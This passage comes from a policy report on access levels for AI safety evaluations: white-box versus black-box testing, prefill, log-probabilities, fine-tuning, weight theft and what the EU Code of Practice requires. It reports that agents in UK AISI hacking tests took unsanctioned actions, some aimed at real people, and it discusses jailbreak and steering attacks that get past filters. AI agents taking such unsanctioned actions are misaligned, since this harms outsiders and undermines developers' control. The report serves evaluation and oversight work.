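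A pass on downloadable weights would cover the hosted levels too, unless the hosted service adds tools that make the model more capable.

### Should evaluators get more access than users?

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need white-box access even to a model that users will only query. With black-box access, auditors can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. If they can fine-tune the model, they can look for abilities that its refusals hide. A developer who knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors would be more likely to notice that flaw if they could inspect the model's internals.

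They also argue that white-box attacks are stronger. For text prompts, later evidence is mixed, since chat attacks beat the gradient-based GCG in the comparison by Sabbaghi and colleagues. The evidence is better for fine-tuning, which nearly always did at least as well as the best prompt attack in the unlearning experiments.

There is also an engineering argument. Engineers who expect a bridge to carry 20 tonnes make sure that it can hold more, because real loads vary and their calculations may be slightly wrong. Evaluators face a similar problem, because they have a few weeks to attack a model that the public may attack for years. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that 10,000 independent attempts all fail is

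(1 − p)^10,000.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in 10,000 attempts falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. A tester who sees no successes can therefore be fairly confident only that p is below about 0.03%. If attackers later make a million similar attempts, about 300 could still succeed. Wider access may let testers find such rare failures without making that many attempts.

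The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the EU's voluntary code, asks developers for this kind of safety margin to allow for tests that failed to bring out everything a model can do and for attackers who get around the safeguards. The code does not require the margin to come from wider access.

A model can resist an attack that needs wide access and still fail against a simpler one. R2D2, for example, resisted GCG but not PAIR. Evaluators with extra access therefore still have to run the attacks that ordinary users could.

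### Objections to wider access

Critics of wider access can argue that it makes a hosted system look more dangerous than it is. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 hacking tests on AI agents. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those tests. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had disabled cyber safeguards and given the models unrestricted internet access to measure their maximum capabilities. It stressed that the public does not get the models in this form.

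This result may be more relevant to the vetted partners who use Mythos 5 than to ordinary users, though the partners presumably don't use the institute's exact set-up. The 8% is clearly not a failure rate for ordinary users.

Wider access also creates security risks for the developer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, lists seven, including theft of the model, stolen login details and accidental exposure of sensitive information. Evaluators who see log-probabilities can work out parts of a model's design, as Carlini and colleagues showed. Anyone who steals an evaluator's login for a model without refusals can use that model too.

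Developers can reduce these risks without refusing access. Casper and colleagues suggest an API that would let auditors run white-box tests on the developer's servers without copying the weights. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. They could also work at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass secrets to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

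These are reasonable answers, but some of the technology isn't ready. In 2024, Casper and colleagues called designing a secure and flexible API an open research problem. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues still thought privacy-preserving tools needed to become more efficient before developers could rely on them at scale. On-site work needs no new technology, so it seems more practical for now.

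Tests with fewer safeguards can also affect outsiders. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that some of the unsanctioned actions in the UK tests targeted real people and organisations. The institute said none of the attempts caused real-world harm, but it changed its testing procedures afterwards. The incident is a good reason to keep running such tests with better isolation.

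Black-box results describe the product that people use, including its filters. A tester who attacks only an unprotected model does not learn whether the filters work, and for models such as Fable 5 the filters may provide most of the protection. A developer deciding whether to launch a hosted service therefore needs black-box results as much as white-box ones.

### Reporting results by level

Much of this disagreement goes away if evaluators publish a separate result for each level of access. Then nobody has to treat a score for an unprotected model as a score for the public service, or the reverse. Casper and colleagues say readers can't properly interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditors had and which methods they used.

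Anthropic reported results for two versions of Claude Opus 5 when it tested whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign. The helpful-only version, which lacks the training to refuse, fell well short of the ability to run one autonomously. The finished version refused the tasks. The two results together are more reassuring than the refusal alone, because an attacker who got past the refusals would still have a model that couldn't run the campaign on its own. If the helpful-only version had succeeded, the service's safety would have depended on refusals and filters.

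The EU's Code of Practice requires something similar. Developers who sign it must compare the risks a model poses when its safeguards are in place to the risks it poses when testers have drawn out its full abilities. They must also describe the access each group of evaluators received. Developers report this to the EU's AI Office but need to publish only a summary, and only where it helps to assess or reduce the risks. Outsiders may therefore never see the results for each level of access.

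Labels such as "grey-box" are too vague for these reports. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. Charnock and colleagues also class access to a helpful-only model with its filters switched off as black-box, because the tester still sees only the answers. A "black-box" score could therefore come from either the public product or a model with almost no protection. Evaluators should list what they could write, read and switch off, along with the time and number of attempts they had.

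Separate reporting does nothing about the security risks, which depend on the access itself.

### What outside evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Government and independent evaluators now often get versions of hosted models with fewer safeguards. They rarely get to examine a closed model's internals.

Between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, and access to its internal monitoring models, CyberScoop reported. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its classifier system and to Claude at several stages of development. UK AISI confirmed that both companies had supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

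The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards.

For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, all through an API. Its list of what OpenAI provided doesn't mention log-probabilities, fine-tuning or the model's internals. OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

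METR had deeper access in another project, which concerned the risk that AI agents act against their developers' wishes, not jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that this access let it put a bound on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR was judging its own work, but this is some evidence that evaluators can draw firmer conclusions when they know more than a model's answers.

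METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 11 evaluations of released models from 2025 and 2026. Developers took part in eight of them, but not in the other three, which covered open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models.

Outside evaluators have had limited time as well as limited access. The Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20. They report that evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

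As written, the code goes further than current practice. Evaluation teams, including outside ones, should get "adequate access", which can include activations, gradients, logits and the version with the fewest safeguards. After a model goes on sale, independent evaluators should have free access to its most capable version, its reasoning and its least protected version. But developers can decide what is appropriate. They can also skip outside evaluation before release if the model is similar to one already judged safe or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which describes practices among its member companies, likewise recommends outside assessments "where appropriate". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that access still depends on the developer's discretion.

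Access levels that require more than queries are the least tested. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model. If that is still true, no independent evaluator has tried embedding, gradient or activation attacks on the leading hosted models. The paper's examples of companies giving evaluators log-probabilities or fine-tuning access date from 2023. Developers of open-weight models also rarely run tampering tests, although they could do so without giving anyone else access.

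### Retesting when a provider adds a feature

Suppose a provider has tested a hosted model through its ordinary API and found only a few working attacks. It is now considering enabling prefill, then log-probabilities, then fine-tuning, while keeping the same original model and filters. Any jailbreak that worked before should still work, because customers can still send the same messages. The low success rate is less likely to hold, because it covers only the inputs and search methods available to the testers at the time.

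| Change | Earlier results that remain valid | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Enable prefill | Working jailbreaks; low scores for people using an app that doesn't offer prefill; tests of the helpful-only model's capabilities | API attacks that had low scores, now combined with prefill; the filters, on answers that a customer began |
| Add log-probabilities | All of the above, and any prefills that worked | Searches for prompts and prefills, now guided by log-probabilities; steering; attempts to work out the model's design |
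| Add fine-tuning | Results for the original model, for customers who can't fine-tune it | All attacks, on a range of fine-tuned versions; data screening; filters; dangerous capabilities after fine-tuning |
| Someone steals the weights | Tests of the model without filters; tests of its capabilities after tampering | Low scores that depended on filters, rate limits or bans; every test for downloadable weights that the provider hasn't yet run |

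Enabling prefill allows new inputs, so the true worst case can get worse. The change can be large, as it was for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Filters on a hosted service might catch many of the harmful answers, but the provider can't know how many without testing.

Log-probabilities don't change the true worst case, but they can help attackers find working inputs that the earlier tests missed. Attackers can also combine them with prefill. The steering attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro needed both, so a provider that tested each feature separately would have missed it. Three optional features give eight possible combinations, and the most important one to test has every feature switched on that a single customer can use.

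Fine-tuning invalidates the most results, because customers can create models that the provider has never tested. It may also weaken the filters. For example, one of the filters on Fable 5 reads the model's internal activations, which fine-tuning changes. A provider with such a filter would have to check that it still works on fine-tuned models. Since nobody can test every customer's model in advance, the provider would also need an automatic check on each new model before the customer can use it.

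Under the Code of Practice, a developer that deliberately makes a material change to a model's capabilities or "affordances" must finish a new risk assessment before offering the change to customers. The code's examples are further training, new tools and more computing power for each answer. It doesn't mention prefill or log-probabilities, so a developer has to decide whether adding either one is a material change. Adding prefill probably should count, given its effect on open-weight models.

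Theft differs from the other changes because the provider doesn't choose when it happens and may not notice, so the provider should run the tests for downloadable weights in advance. How much the results matter then depends on the chance of theft. Take the invented Model B, which gave useful help on 1.8% of hazardous tasks through chat and 60% from its weights. If the chance of theft is t, and the thief would publish the weights, the expected useful help is

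t × 60% + (1 − t) × 1.8%.

The two terms are equal when t is about 3%, so a small chance of theft can add as much risk as all the jailbreaks of the hosted service. A thief who kept the copy private would expose it to fewer attackers, but a group that can steal a leading model can probably also fine-tune it.

The Code of Practice treats theft mainly as a security problem. Developers must specify which kinds of attackers their security should stop, and protect the weights until they publish or delete them. If someone copies the weights in a serious breach, the developer normally has five days to report it after learning that the model was involved. The code exempts models that are less capable than one already available for download, which makes sense because a thief could download the better model instead. But it doesn't specify how to compare models, so it is unclear whether the exemption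 covers a model that is weaker overall but stronger in biology.
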